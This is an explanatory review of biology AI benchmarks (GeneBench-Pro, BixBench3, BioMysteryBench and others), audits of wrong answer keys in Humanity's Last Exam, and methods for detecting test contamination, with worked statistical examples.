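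BABE also tries to measure how well models handle chains of reasoning. In some sets of three questions, the solver needs the answer to one to work out the next, so an early mistake carries over. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.1 on the questions labelled this way and 55.2 on the independent ones, but GPT-5.1's two scores differed by only a point. The result is unclear partly because of how the questions were labelled. Zhou and colleagues define the labels by whether the questions depend on each other, but their reviewers applied them according to whether a question concerned the source's central ideas, which it can do without depending on any other question.

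BABE answers the complaint about recall only in part, because a model trained after a paper came out may remember its conclusion.

### Withheld measurements

The answers in CellChain, the benchmark in which Xia and colleagues swapped the records of two cell lines, come from measurements and treatment records rather than a paper's conclusions. A case can include evidence at several biological scales, such as what a protein does, which pathway it belongs to and how gene activity changed after a treatment. In 240 of the 590 cases, the model has to judge how badly a cell needs a particular gene, and in another 240 it has to judge which of two cell lines is more sensitive to a drug. In the remaining 110, it has to identify the cytokine (an immune signalling protein) that researchers had added to a sample of blood cells.

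For the gene cases, the correct answers come from DepMap, a database that records how much the loss of each gene harms a cell's growth. A score of −1.05 or lower counts as a strong need for the gene, −0.75 to −0.55 as an intermediate one, and −0.25 or higher as weak or absent. Xia and colleagues dropped every gene whose score fell in the gaps between these ranges, since a small measurement error could have moved it into another category. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes the borderline cases that a working biologist can't avoid. Six researchers with PhD-level training checked a sample of 150 cases and passed 142.

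The best accuracy was 57.5% on gene need, 75.5% on cytokines and 70.8% on drug sensitivity. These figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks offer three, four and two options respectively. After the correction for blind guessing used earlier for multiple-choice exams, they correspond to knowing about 36%, 67% and 42% of the answers. The drug score is therefore much closer to guesswork than the cytokine score, although the raw accuracies differ by less than five percentage points.

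Models did not reliably improve when Xia and colleagues gave them more kinds of evidence, which suggests that the models had trouble deciding which evidence was relevant.

### Untidy data from the laboratory

Researchers choose figures for their papers partly because the figures are clear. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built on such figures may miss the ambiguous images, failed experiments and conflicting observations of everyday laboratory work. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, OpenAI built BioBasicsBench with Ligo, an enzyme design company. Its 100 tasks come from real experiments and include photographs of gels and bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. The AI agent being tested has to interpret the material, spot mistakes and judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion.

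GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8%, both at a setting that allows long reasoning. The gap between the two models is far wider than on LifeSciBench.

Many of the remaining errors seem to involve connecting an image to the experiment behind it. In one task, the agent had to use colony PCR to find which bacterial colony carried the intended DNA. This method copies a stretch of DNA from several colonies, and the length of the copies shows which colony is the right one. GPT-6 Astra correctly saw two patterns of bands but matched them to the wrong experimental identities, so it picked the wrong colony.

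In a counting task, the same model missed some colonies and marked empty spots as colonies, ending up about 12% above the reference count. These two kinds of error offset each other, so the total can hide many mistakes. On a plate with 100 colonies, a model that missed 10 and marked 22 empty spots would report 112, a 12% error in the total despite 32 individual mistakes. DeepTech does not say who produced the reference count, and on a crowded plate two careful people could easily disagree by several colonies.

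### Simulated data and a known answer

Reading a plate is usually only the start of an analysis. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) contains 129 problems in genetics and related fields, each requiring a series of statistical decisions. The agent receives data files, a short description of the experiment and a quantity to estimate, but no instructions about the method. Each problem has 3 to 13 points (median six) at which a plausible but wrong choice changes the final answer. Li and Ho estimate that an expert working alone would need 10 to 40 hours for a typical problem.

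All the data are simulated. Li and Ho, who work at OpenAI, wrote the programs that generate the data, so they know which samples are faulty and what causes what. They run a series of plausible but wrong analyses and check that each gives a clearly different answer from the correct one. They also check that harmless choices, such as a slightly stricter cutoff for poor-quality samples, still give an accepted answer.

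The official answer is the best estimate an analyst could make from the files, even where the simulation used a slightly different value. For example, if the program gives each of 1,000 people a 10% chance of carrying an allele, the simulated group could easily contain 92 or 109 carriers by chance. The agent sees only those people's data, so grading against 10% could mark a correct analysis wrong.

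Simulation doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes in the answer key. Eleven outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems, and Li and Ho withdrew two as beyond repair. They corrected another whose reference solution incorrectly implemented a standard method for estimating genetic correlation, so an agent that used the correct method could have failed. They had already discarded three of the 103 problems in GeneBench, the April 2026 predecessor, and redesigned 54 others, mostly to make them harder.

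### Carrier risk after a negative test

One GeneBench-Pro problem concerns DRX1, an invented gene for a recessive disease. The agent has to estimate the chance that a person with a negative carrier test is a carrier anyway, and then the chance that this person and a partner will conceive an affected child. The following version is simpler and uses made-up numbers.

A laboratory tests 1,000 people from one ancestry group, and 80 are positive. The raw data show that 20 of these positives are artefacts, because a similar stretch of DNA elsewhere in the genome produced a signal that looks like a disease-causing deletion. That leaves 60 true positives and 940 people who should count as negative.

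The test also misses some carriers. The laboratory ran it on 200 known carriers, and it detected 174 (87%). However, 150 of these people came from a different ancestry group, in which the test detected 144 (96%). In the group of interest it detected only 30 of 50 (60%), because many carriers there have a deletion that the test often misses.

The 60 true positives therefore come from about 60/0.60 = 100 carriers. The test missed 40 of them, so the risk after a negative result is 40/940, or 4.3%. An agent that uses the overall detection rate gets 60/0.87, or about 69 carriers, concludes that the test missed nine, and estimates the risk as 9/940, or about 1.0%. The arithmetic is right and the result looks plausible, but it is less than a quarter of the correct value.

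The partner comes from a list of 500 people. The laboratory tested all 100 who have a family history of the disease and found that 20% are carriers. It tested only 50 of the other 400 and found that 4% are carriers. Both figures allow for missed carriers. Across the full list, the expected number of carriers is 20 + 16 = 36, or 7.2%. Among the 150 people with test results, the expected number is 22, or 14.7%, because people with a family history are overrepresented.

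Two carriers have a one in four chance of conceiving an affected child, so the final answer is 0.043 × 0.072 × 1/4, or about 1 in 1,300. The table compares this with the results of four faulty analyses.

| Analysis | Risk after a negative test | Partner's chance of being a carrier | Chance of an affected child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.3% | 7.2% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Artefacts left in | 5.8% | 7.2% | 1 in 960 |
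| Overall detection rate | 1.0% | 7.2% | 1 in 5,800 |
| Tested partners only | 4.3% | 14.7% | 1 in 640 |
| Overall detection rate and tested partners only | 1.0% | 14.7% | 1 in 2,900 |

An agent that makes both mistakes in the last row gets closer to the right answer than one that only uses the wrong detection rate, because one error lowers the estimate and the other raises it. With slightly different numbers, the errors could cancel completely. To guard against this, the original DRX1 problem requires five quantities, including the intermediate ones, and an attempt passes only if every graded value is within tolerance.

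### Noticing a problem without acting on it

An agent could write in its notes that the test works less well in one ancestry group and still use the overall rate. Li and Ho found this pattern in many failed attempts, where the model noticed a problem in the data, treated it as minor data cleaning, and kept using a method that the problem had made invalid.

In one task, the agent had to estimate how a genetic variant affects the amount of a protein, using measurements of six fragments of that protein. The variant distorted the measurements of some fragments. GPT-5.5 corrected for differences between laboratory plates but then averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol found that two fragments responded differently from the rest and correctly left them out. Li and Ho base this diagnosis on selected attempts and the models' own accounts of their reasoning, so it is only suggestive and doesn't measure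 how often each kind of error occurs.

GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of its attempts in June at its highest reasoning setting and 3.7% when it answered without reasoning first. OpenAI's September table lists 32.3% for the same model, presumably because the settings were different. The best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 16.0%. In June, OpenAI predicted that models might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, but GPT-6 Astra scored only 37.1% in September.

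Success rates varied widely around the average. Given about ten attempts at each problem, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved 46% of the problems and solved 30% at least half the time. Scores also depend on which problems a tester has. Li and Ho gave 50 of the problems to the testing company Artificial Analysis, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 16.3% of its attempts on those. If Artificial Analysis reports a much lower score than OpenAI for the same model, the most likely reason is that its problems are harder.

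### Real samples with a known history

Questions about real data can also have definite answers if they concern something that the experimenters controlled or checked separately. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions of this kind. In one, researchers had disabled a gene in some samples, and the agent must identify it from the activity of the other genes. In another, the agent must use RNA data to name the virus infecting a patient, and the official answer comes from a separate PCR test. The agent may use any method and can download software and reference data.

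The question writers had to submit an analysis showing that the data contain the relevant signal, but they didn't have to be able to solve the questions from scratch. Such an analysis is much easier when one already knows the answer, so the benchmark can include questions that human experts can't solve. Up to five experts tried each question, and 76 questions were solved by at least one of them. Anthropic removed four of the unsolved questions as faulty and kept 23.

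Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the questions that experts had solved and 23.5% on those they had not. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had the highest score on the unsolved questions, 30%.

Those successes are less dependable than the percentages suggest. When Opus 4.6 got an expert-solved problem right at least once in five tries, it got it right four or five times in 86% of cases. For problems that no expert had solved, it did so in only 44% of cases, and in another 44% it was right just once or twice. Some of these may be lucky guesses. A model whose guesses each have a one in ten chance of being right will get at least one right in five tries about 41% of the time.

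BioMysteryBench also provides evidence that models can still use recall when a question supplies raw data. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes recognised sequences and molecular patterns that the human experts had identified with algorithms or databases. The model still has to find the pattern in data that may be new to it, which is different from remembering the answer to an exam question. But this is closer to an experienced pathologist recognising a tumour than to someone working out a mechanism. On at least one question, Claude's prior knowledge misled it.

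Genentech and Roche took a similar approach in CompBioBench, which has 100 tasks. They altered real datasets or scrambled the labels, which gave them known answers and kept much of the natural noise. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81% overall and 69% on the hardest questions.

### The analyses behind a whole paper

The original BixBench gave agents real biological datasets and compared their conclusions with those of the scientists who had analysed them. The 20 tasks in *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) require far more work. In each task, the agent starts with the raw data from a published study, 67 gigabytes on average, and must produce 4 to 14 output files. One file might count the RNA molecules from each gene, and a later one might list the genes whose activity differs between two groups. A program compares each file with the version from the study, and the task score is the share of files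 that match closely enough.

In August, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score among 13 models, at 0.48. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 0.47 at less than half the cost. Attempts took 6.8 hours and cost $43 on average, and the largest took 24 hours and cost $525. By mid-October, Edison Scientific had extended its results page to 20 models.

Files that an agent can produce directly from the raw data scored 0.30 on average across all models, and files that require three or more stages of analysis scored 0.24. The gap should have been much larger if agents had failed mainly because errors built up over a long analysis. Most of the failures seem to have happened by the time the agent produced its first table.

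A model judge that reviewed the attempts found many failures that had little to do with biology. Agents stopped before finishing or kept repeating a failing command, and both problems were about twice as common among the lowest-scoring quarter of attempts as overall. Low-scoring attempts were also more likely to involve trouble installing software, incomplete data or made-up placeholder results.

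Models with similar average scores could have quite different strengths. The average scores of GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 were only 0.02 apart, but on a task about gene regulation in fruit flies, GLM 5.2 scored 0.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.25. Because there are only 20 tasks, a laboratory should probably check the scores on those closest to its own work before relying on the average.

### Choosing the next experiment

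BixBench3 specifies which analyses the agent must carry out. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, tests whether agents can decide what to do next. It uses 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. For each one, the agent receives everything the laboratory knew at the time and must commit to a next step, which is marked against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

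GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The five agents tested were much better at interpreting past experiments than at planning new ones. They met 47% of the criteria for identifying something, but only 21% of those for choosing or ranking. No agent ever met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

A laboratory's decision is not necessarily the only sensible one, so Reilly and colleagues checked whether the criteria were reasonable. They gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint for each of five decisions that all the agents had got wrong, and it then got all five right. One decision was between two ways of cutting DNA into fragments. All the agents preferred the one with the larger main peak and overlooked a broad band of uncut DNA. After a hint to consider the whole distribution of fragment sizes, GPT-6 Astra made the same choice as the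 laboratory.

This is reasonable evidence that the model had the necessary knowledge, but some of the hints revealed a lot. In a drug-response task, four of the five agents had already designed the experiment the laboratory chose, but ranked it second. GPT-6 Astra's hint was to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander, which nearly gives the answer away. Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, which offers to produce such tasks for others, so they benefit from showing that current models have a gap to fill.

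### Certainty, realism and software trouble

Published analyses have the advantage of being real, but a capable analyst may not reproduce them. Li and Ho point out that this problem grows with each step. Suppose an analysis has six steps, and at each one an expert has an 85% chance of making the same choice as the original researchers and otherwise makes an equally defensible one. The expert will match the whole analysis only 38% of the time (0.85⁶). A model that scores 38% on such a benchmark might therefore be making no scientific mistakes.

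As Anthropic recounts, a 2011 paper reported a genetic variant that predicts who will respond to the diabetes drug metformin. The following year, a large trial found no such effect in people with pre-diabetes. An analysis that combined five groups of patients then concluded that the effect was real but smaller than first reported. If an answer key had been based on any one of these studies, a careful reader of the others would have been marked wrong.

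Koch avoids most of this by telling the agent which methods to use. That makes the published files a fairer standard, but BixBench3 then barely tests whether an agent can choose a suitable method. Any errors in the original papers also end up in its answer key.

GeneBench-Pro tests the choice of method, and its answers are more certain than those of any benchmark based on published conclusions, but its data may be tidier than real data. Li and Ho acknowledge that they don't reproduce the missing documentation, large size and odd irregularities of real studies. They also choose which faults the data contain, so an agent could learn to look for a planted fault without becoming much better at real research. The values can also be unusual. The official answers to the DRX1 problem are a 3.96% risk after a negative test and a 0.277% chance of an affected child, which together imply that about 28%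 of potential partners are carriers. That is far higher than for most recessive diseases, so an analyst who expected typical values might wrongly suspect an error.

Questions about samples with a known history, as in BioMysteryBench, look like the best compromise between certainty about the answer and realism. Their main limitation is that they mostly cover what a sample is or what someone did to it. Biologists more often want to know why something happened, and no record of the sample can answer that question.

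Scores on long tasks are also harder to interpret, because a low score may reflect poor biology or trouble with software. In GeneBench-Pro, the software is already installed, and Li and Ho exclude the fewer than 1% of attempts that fail for technical reasons. In BixBench3, the agent must build a working analysis from raw files as part of the task. That is a fair test of whether an agent can do the whole job, but it makes the score a poor measure of biological reasoning.

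A tester could separate errors in processing raw data from errors in later steps by running each task a second time with the correct early files supplied. If an agent produces 20% of the later files correctly from raw data but 60% from a correct table of gene counts, much of its trouble lies in processing the raw data. Better software support might then help it more than better knowledge of biology.

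## Checking that the official answers are right

Very difficult exam questions, like tasks based on experimental data, often have no textbook answer, so the answer key depends largely on whoever wrote the question. If the writer made a mistake, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. The best-studied case is Humanity's Last Exam. Several groups have rechecked its biology answers since 2025, with quite different results.

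### Building Humanity's Last Exam

The organisers invited specialists to submit questions that current models could not answer. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed.

Each question first went to a group of models that included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question moved on only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could move on even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that passed this screening. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve their questions,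 and about 6,000 became candidates. The organisers and expert reviewers chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set from these candidates.

Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* had to supply a detailed solution, but nobody else had to confirm that it was right. The review instructions in the preprint (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) let reviewers skip verifying an answer if it would take more than five minutes. Reviewers mainly judged whether a question followed the guidelines. After the release, the organisers asked the public to report errors and checked each report themselves.

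They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. This makes the exam harder to pass by looking things up. But answers that are easy to find are also easy to confirm, so this probably removed some of the questions least likely to have a wrong official answer.

### Estimates of the error rate

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. An agent that searches and reads papers examined the questions, and independent specialists also took part (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse found that published research directly contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of the official answers and supported about half, while roughly another 20% depended on interpretation. It also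 released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

The organisers had done their own audits before the release. They recruited students from leading US universities to solve 200 questions in full, and discussed each suspected error with the student and the question's author until they agreed. They then removed or revised other questions with similar problems and repeated the audit on 200 new ones. Their final estimate was that 15.4% of the public questions had errors. If that estimate comes from a single sample of 200, the true figure could easily be from 10% to 20%.

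After FutureHouse's audit, the organisers reported a separate review of a biology, chemistry and health subset, with several experts per question. About 18% of the questions failed this review, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to fail a question.

| Audit | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers, before release | samples of 200, all subjects | an error agreed after discussion | 15.4% |
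| Organisers, later review | biology, chemistry and health | disagreement after review by several experts | about 18% |
| The same review, recounted | biology, chemistry and health | one dissenting expert | 25% |
| FutureHouse | text-only chemistry and biology | published evidence against the answer | 29% |

### Why the audits disagree

Much of the difference comes from how many reviewers must object before an answer is counted as wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 official answers are wrong and three reviewers check each one. Each reviewer spots a wrong answer 60% of the time and mistakenly objects to a right one 5% of the time. If one objection is enough, the audit will flag about 19 of the wrong answers and 11 of the right ones, 30 in all. If two reviewers have to object, it will flag about 13 wrong answers and perhaps one right one. The estimated error rate is therefore 30% under the first rule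 and 14% under the second, while the true rate is 20%.

The organisers defend their stricter rule by pointing to cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer and the others did not. Such cases are a good reason to have several reviewers, but a lone dissenter may also be the only person who knows of a paper that refutes the official answer. Letting reviewers and authors discuss the evidence seems better than counting votes under either rule.

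They also say that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options. This is a fair objection to checking answers with a literature search, since a paper that supports a better answer outside the list doesn't make the official choice wrong.

Their other argument is that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily check in the literature. This argument is weaker, because the organisers also say that every question has a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". An answer known only from one laboratory's experience is hard to confirm or refute, which makes the question a poor test item even if its author is right.

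For the biology and chemistry questions, the share of faulty answers is probably between 18% and 29%. Narrowing that range would require agreement on how to treat disputed questions. The physics part of the exam also has faulty answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a wrong or unphysical official answer for 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept only 116 of 202 questions after physicists audited them, but they excluded questions that were ambiguous or left out a necessary assumption as well as those with wrong answers.

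### Repairing the exam

The largest audit is *HLE-Verified* (2026), by Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They tried to check all 2,500 questions and repair the faulty ones. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its written solution, while several models attempted it eight times. In-house experts then decided whether the question could stay unchanged. If it seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them.

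This process passed 668 questions, repaired 1,143 and left 689 uncertain. The 73% that did not pass are not all wrong, because a question passed only if there was positive evidence that it was sound, and some of the repairs changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores.

Among the biology and medicine items that didn't pass unchanged, more than 92% had a valid question, but 38.2% had an invalid answer. If biology items passed at the same rate as the whole exam (27%), about 28% of all the biology answers would be wrong, which is very close to FutureHouse's figure. The published results don't give the biology pass rate, so the match could be a coincidence.

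One of the corrected questions describes a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the muscles that move the eye. The original key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network of cells running through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the textbook one, the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

Models scored about 7 to 10 points higher overall on the corrected exam, and about 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had changed. For example, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3% overall and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the changed questions. The ratio of these gains suggests that about a quarter of the questions in the text-only exam had changed.

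However, models may have influenced the corrections. Experts could review a question again if strong models consistently failed it, and models proposed some of the repairs. A wrong official answer was less likely to be noticed if the models gave the same answer. Human experts made the final decisions, and Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, no more than its rivals, so there is no sign that the process favoured the company's models, though it could still have favoured language models in general.

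### Why difficult questions collect wrong answers

Keeping only questions that models fail removes most of the questions with correct official answers and almost none of those with wrong ones. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 30 (3%) have a wrong official answer. The models solve 85% of the other 970. The organisers reject these as too easy, which leaves about 146. The models' answers almost never match the 30 wrong official answers, so all 30 of those questions look difficult and stay in. About 176 questions remain, and 17% of them have a wrong official answer.

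In general, if a share *w* of the submitted answers is wrong and the models solve a share *s* of the sound questions, the share of wrong answers among the survivors is

*w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)).

The share of wrong official answers rises as the models used for filtering improve. If the models solved 95% of the sound questions, only about 49 sound questions would remain, and 38% of the remaining set would have wrong official answers. The formula slightly overstates the effect, because a model sometimes shares the question writer's misconception and gives the same wrong answer, so the organisers reject the question.

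About 19% of attempted submissions to Humanity's Last Exam got past the models used to screen them. If every question with a wrong answer got through, screening multiplied the share of questions with wrong answers by about 5.4. An error rate of 29% would then require only about 5.4% of the submitted answers to be wrong, which would be weak evidence that contributors were careless. This estimate is rough because some attempts were probably second tries at the same question and human review followed the screening.

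The scores on HLE-Verified fit this explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 47.5% on the changed questions after correction but 36.4% on the corrected exam as a whole, and Grok 4.1 scored 43.1% and 29.0% respectively. The repaired questions were easier than the rest. We would expect this if many of them got into the exam because their official answers were wrong, but the use of models in the repairs could also have raised the scores on these questions.

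*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs to measure how much more common wrong labels are among images that models get wrong. People had relabelled the photographs twice, so the faulty labels were known. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but among the 1,892 images that all 66 image-recognition models got wrong, 61% were. Only 11% of those 1,892 images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard item a benchmark builder would want.

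When a test keeps only questions that a model failed, careful human selection afterwards may remove many of those with wrong official answers. ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, also began with images that a model had misclassified, but people then picked out the clear ones. Guo estimates that about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet. However, a specialist may need hours to check a biology question, while a person can check a photograph in seconds.

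Wrong official answers are also common in benchmarks that nobody screened in this way. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) checked a sample of MMLU questions by hand, tracing them to their original sources where possible, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined. These included unclear questions and options as well as wrong answers. The researchers released the checked questions as MMLU-Redux, with a label for the type of error in each, but did not replace MMLU's official answers with their own corrections. They also found it difficult to repair the benchmark automatically.

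### How wrong keys change a score

Let *e* be the share of official answers that are wrong, *a* the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and *m* the share of the faulty questions on which it happens to give the official answer. The observed score is

(1 − *e*)*a* + *em*.

If 40 of the official answers on a 200-question test are wrong, a model that solves 75% of the other questions and never matches a wrong official answer gets 120 points, or 60%. A perfect solver's score equals the share of questions whose official answers are right, which is 80% here. For the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, this ceiling would be about 82% by the organisers' main estimate of the error rate and 71% by FutureHouse's.

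Wrong keys also shrink the measured gap between strong and weak models. Suppose the 200 questions are multiple choice with five options. If every key were right, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 60%, 40 percentage points behind a perfect solver. If 40 keys are wrong, the model is marked correct on 96 of the 160 sound questions and, by luck, on about four of the faulty ones, for a total of 50%. The perfect solver gets 80%, so the gap shrinks to 30 percentage points.

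The uncertainty about the answer key matters more as models improve. The highest score in OpenAI's September table for Humanity's Last Exam was 65.0%. If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong and the model matched none of them, it answered 77% of the remaining questions correctly. If a quarter are wrong, that figure rises to 87%, or to about 82% if the model received credit on 15% of the faulty questions. A rate of 15% is plausible because models scored roughly 8% to 20% on the original versions of the changed questions. We can't tell from the published score whether the model still fails nearly a quarter of the questions whose official answers are right, or only about an eighth.

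Errors in the answer key seem to affect models' scores more than their rankings. *From Small to Large* describes an audit of medical answer keys in which Claude Opus 5.5 examined 612 questions, mostly ones on which the leading models disagreed or that all twelve models missed. Claude had to choose its own answer before judging the official one, and a second reviewer then tried to defend the official answer. After this review, 125 questions remained flagged. Removing them raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the ranking only by breaking a tie between two models.

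No doctor reviewed those 125 questions, so some of the flags may be mistakes that the auditor shares with the models it was checking. Among the questions that every model missed, 94 had at least eight models agreeing on the same unofficial answer. The flag stood in 59 of these and did not stand in the other 35. When strong models agree on an unofficial answer, the question clearly deserves a second look, but the official answer may still be right.

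### A procedure for checking the key

The most useful check is to have specialists solve the questions without seeing the official answers. A reviewer who knows the official answer can easily overlook a better one. Two solvers from the right subfield are a reasonable minimum. If either disagrees with the official answer, the question's author should have a chance to reply to the objection. The author shouldn't have the final say, so a third specialist can settle any remaining dispute.

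The tester should then search the literature for evidence against each answer, as FutureHouse did. Question writers tend to look for support for their own answers, and in biology they can usually find some. An agent can do the first search across hundreds of questions, but a specialist needs to read the passages it cites and check that they concern the same organism, cell type and conditions as the question. One contradictory paper isn't enough to reject an answer, since the paper may be wrong.

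Model responses can show which questions most need expert review. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) used them this way to check the 380 multiple-choice questions in *BioEVAL*, a bioengineering benchmark. They mixed the 20 questions that the fewest of 21 models had answered correctly with 20 that every model had got right. Experts from 17 research groups reviewed the shuffled list without knowing which set each question came from.

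The experts wanted to revise or remove 16 of the 20 hardest questions and 5 of the 20 easiest. They often objected to ambiguous wording, superlatives such as "least important", or a second defensible option. Ye and colleagues withheld all 21 flagged questions and recalculated the scores on the remaining 359, which probably raised them noticeably. The best model scored 90% on the 359 questions, or about 323 correct. If it had answered none of the 16 flagged hard questions correctly, its score on all 380 would have been about 86%.

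The experts flagged 21 questions, but they reviewed only 40 of the 380, so others may also have problems. If they had flagged the remaining 340 at the same rate as the easiest 20, they would have flagged about 85 more. A tester who reviews questions with extreme scores should therefore also review a random sample of the rest. If experts flag 10 questions in a random sample of 100, they would probably flag between 5% and 17% of the rest.

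Auditing only the questions a model failed adds a further bias, because removing questions can then almost only raise that model's score. Ansari and colleagues examined only physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. After the audit, its score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The model had originally earned the equivalent of about 96 correct answers out of 202, which would be 82% of the 116 retained questions. Removing failed questions is therefore enough to explain the whole increase. The experts may have been right about every question they rejected, but the audit could not find wrong official answers that the model had matched.

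*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a more precise way to choose questions for review, based on how models of different ability answer them. On a sound question, 30% of weak models and 90% of strong ones might match the key. If the key is wrong, the pattern often reverses, because strong models find the real answer while some weak ones match the key by luck. Of the questions this method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of those it didn't flag. Strong models can also share a misconception, so an expert still needs to review a flagged question before the key is changed.

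Testers should keep a record of the wrong answers they find, along with the corrections. In the same analysis, one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers during training) agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Such high agreement is unlikely unless the developers trained the model on the benchmark or tuned it too closely to the scores.

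## Checking whether the model has seen the answers

Contamination means that the model has seen the test questions or their answers, either in its training data or through web search during the test. It usually raises a model's score, unlike errors in the answer key, which usually lower it. Developers rarely publish their training data, so testers mostly have to infer contamination from how a model behaves, and none of their methods is fully reliable.

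### Four ways an answer can reach a model

Suppose a question asks why a drug kills mouse cells unless they have lost a certain transporter protein. The official answer is that the transporter carries the drug into the cell.

The model may have trained on a web page containing this exact question and its answer, or on a paraphrase, perhaps from a student forum or a translated question bank. It may also have trained on the paper that reported the experiment, which states the explanation in its abstract. A model with web search may find any of these pages during the test.

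A held-out set (questions the tester keeps private) prevents only the first two. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private clinical genomics test whose questions come from published case reports. Nobody has leaked the test, but the case reports are on the open web, so a model can remember which gene caused which patient's disease.

Source papers are a bigger problem in biology than in mathematics or physics, where a question writer can change the numbers in a problem and work out the new answer. Getting a new result for the transporter experiment would mean running it, so biology question writers usually use published results, as in BABE and BixBench3.

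Angulo and colleagues count a model's prior access to a paper as contamination only if it lets the model score without using the ability the tester claims to measure. If a hospital wants to know whether a model is familiar with the literature on drug resistance, remembering the transporter paper should count in the model's favor. But if a company claims that its model can work out a mechanism from experimental evidence, the same memory makes the result useless as evidence for that claim. A tester should therefore decide what the score is supposed to show before looking for contamination.

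The answer can also be in a model's training data when it is in none of the documents used to write the question. For example, a question may ask which of several genes causes a disease, using only evidence from 2023. If another laboratory identified the gene in 2025, a model trained in 2026 may have seen that result.

### How much leaked answers add to a score

If a model knows a share *c* of the questions by heart and its accuracy on the rest is *a*, its score is

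*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 20% of a 200-question test (*c*) and gets 60% of the other questions right (*a*). It answers 40 questions correctly from memory and 96 of the other 160, so it scores 68%. Another model that scores 65% without any leaked answers is better at the task but ranks lower.

The same leak raises the score much less when the model would have done well anyway. It adds *c*(1 − *a*), which is 8 percentage points when *a* is 60% but only 1 point when *a* is 95%. Contamination therefore inflates scores most on hard benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam.

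The formula treats the memorised questions as typical of the test. If they are mostly well-known textbook problems that the model could have solved anyway, the leak adds less to the score. A model can also memorise a question without this changing its answer. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) takes this distinction from earlier research on contamination.

Working out a model's accuracy on unseen questions from its score is harder because *c*, the share of the test it has memorised, is usually unknown. A score of 68% could mean 60% accuracy on unseen questions with a fifth of the test memorised, or about 64% with a tenth memorised.

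### Looking for traces in the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for text from the test. A program splits each question into short runs of consecutive words, say 13 at a time, and looks for the same runs in the training data. Usually only the developer can run this search. The result depends on the length of the runs and details such as how punctuation is handled. Braun points out that published analyses have used different settings, so they are not directly comparable.

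Text overlap can wrongly suggest that a model has seen the answers. Medical questions share stock openings about patients arriving at the emergency department, and hundreds of papers may print the same protein sequence. A match can also come from a page that has the question but no answer.

Searching for matching text fails worst on paraphrases. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, on reworded test questions. Its scores rose to the level of GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, and the search would have missed the reworded questions in its training data.

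People who can't see the training data can still test a model for signs that it was trained on the questions. One test measures how much probability the model assigns to each question's wording. Braun's review finds that such tests do little better than chance when the seen and unseen texts are otherwise alike. Another test compares the probability the model assigns to the questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in shuffled orders. The order is unrelated to the biology, so a model that assigns the published order a higher probability has probably been trained on the file. A positive result is good evidence, but the test misses questions that appeared in the training data one at a time or in a different order.

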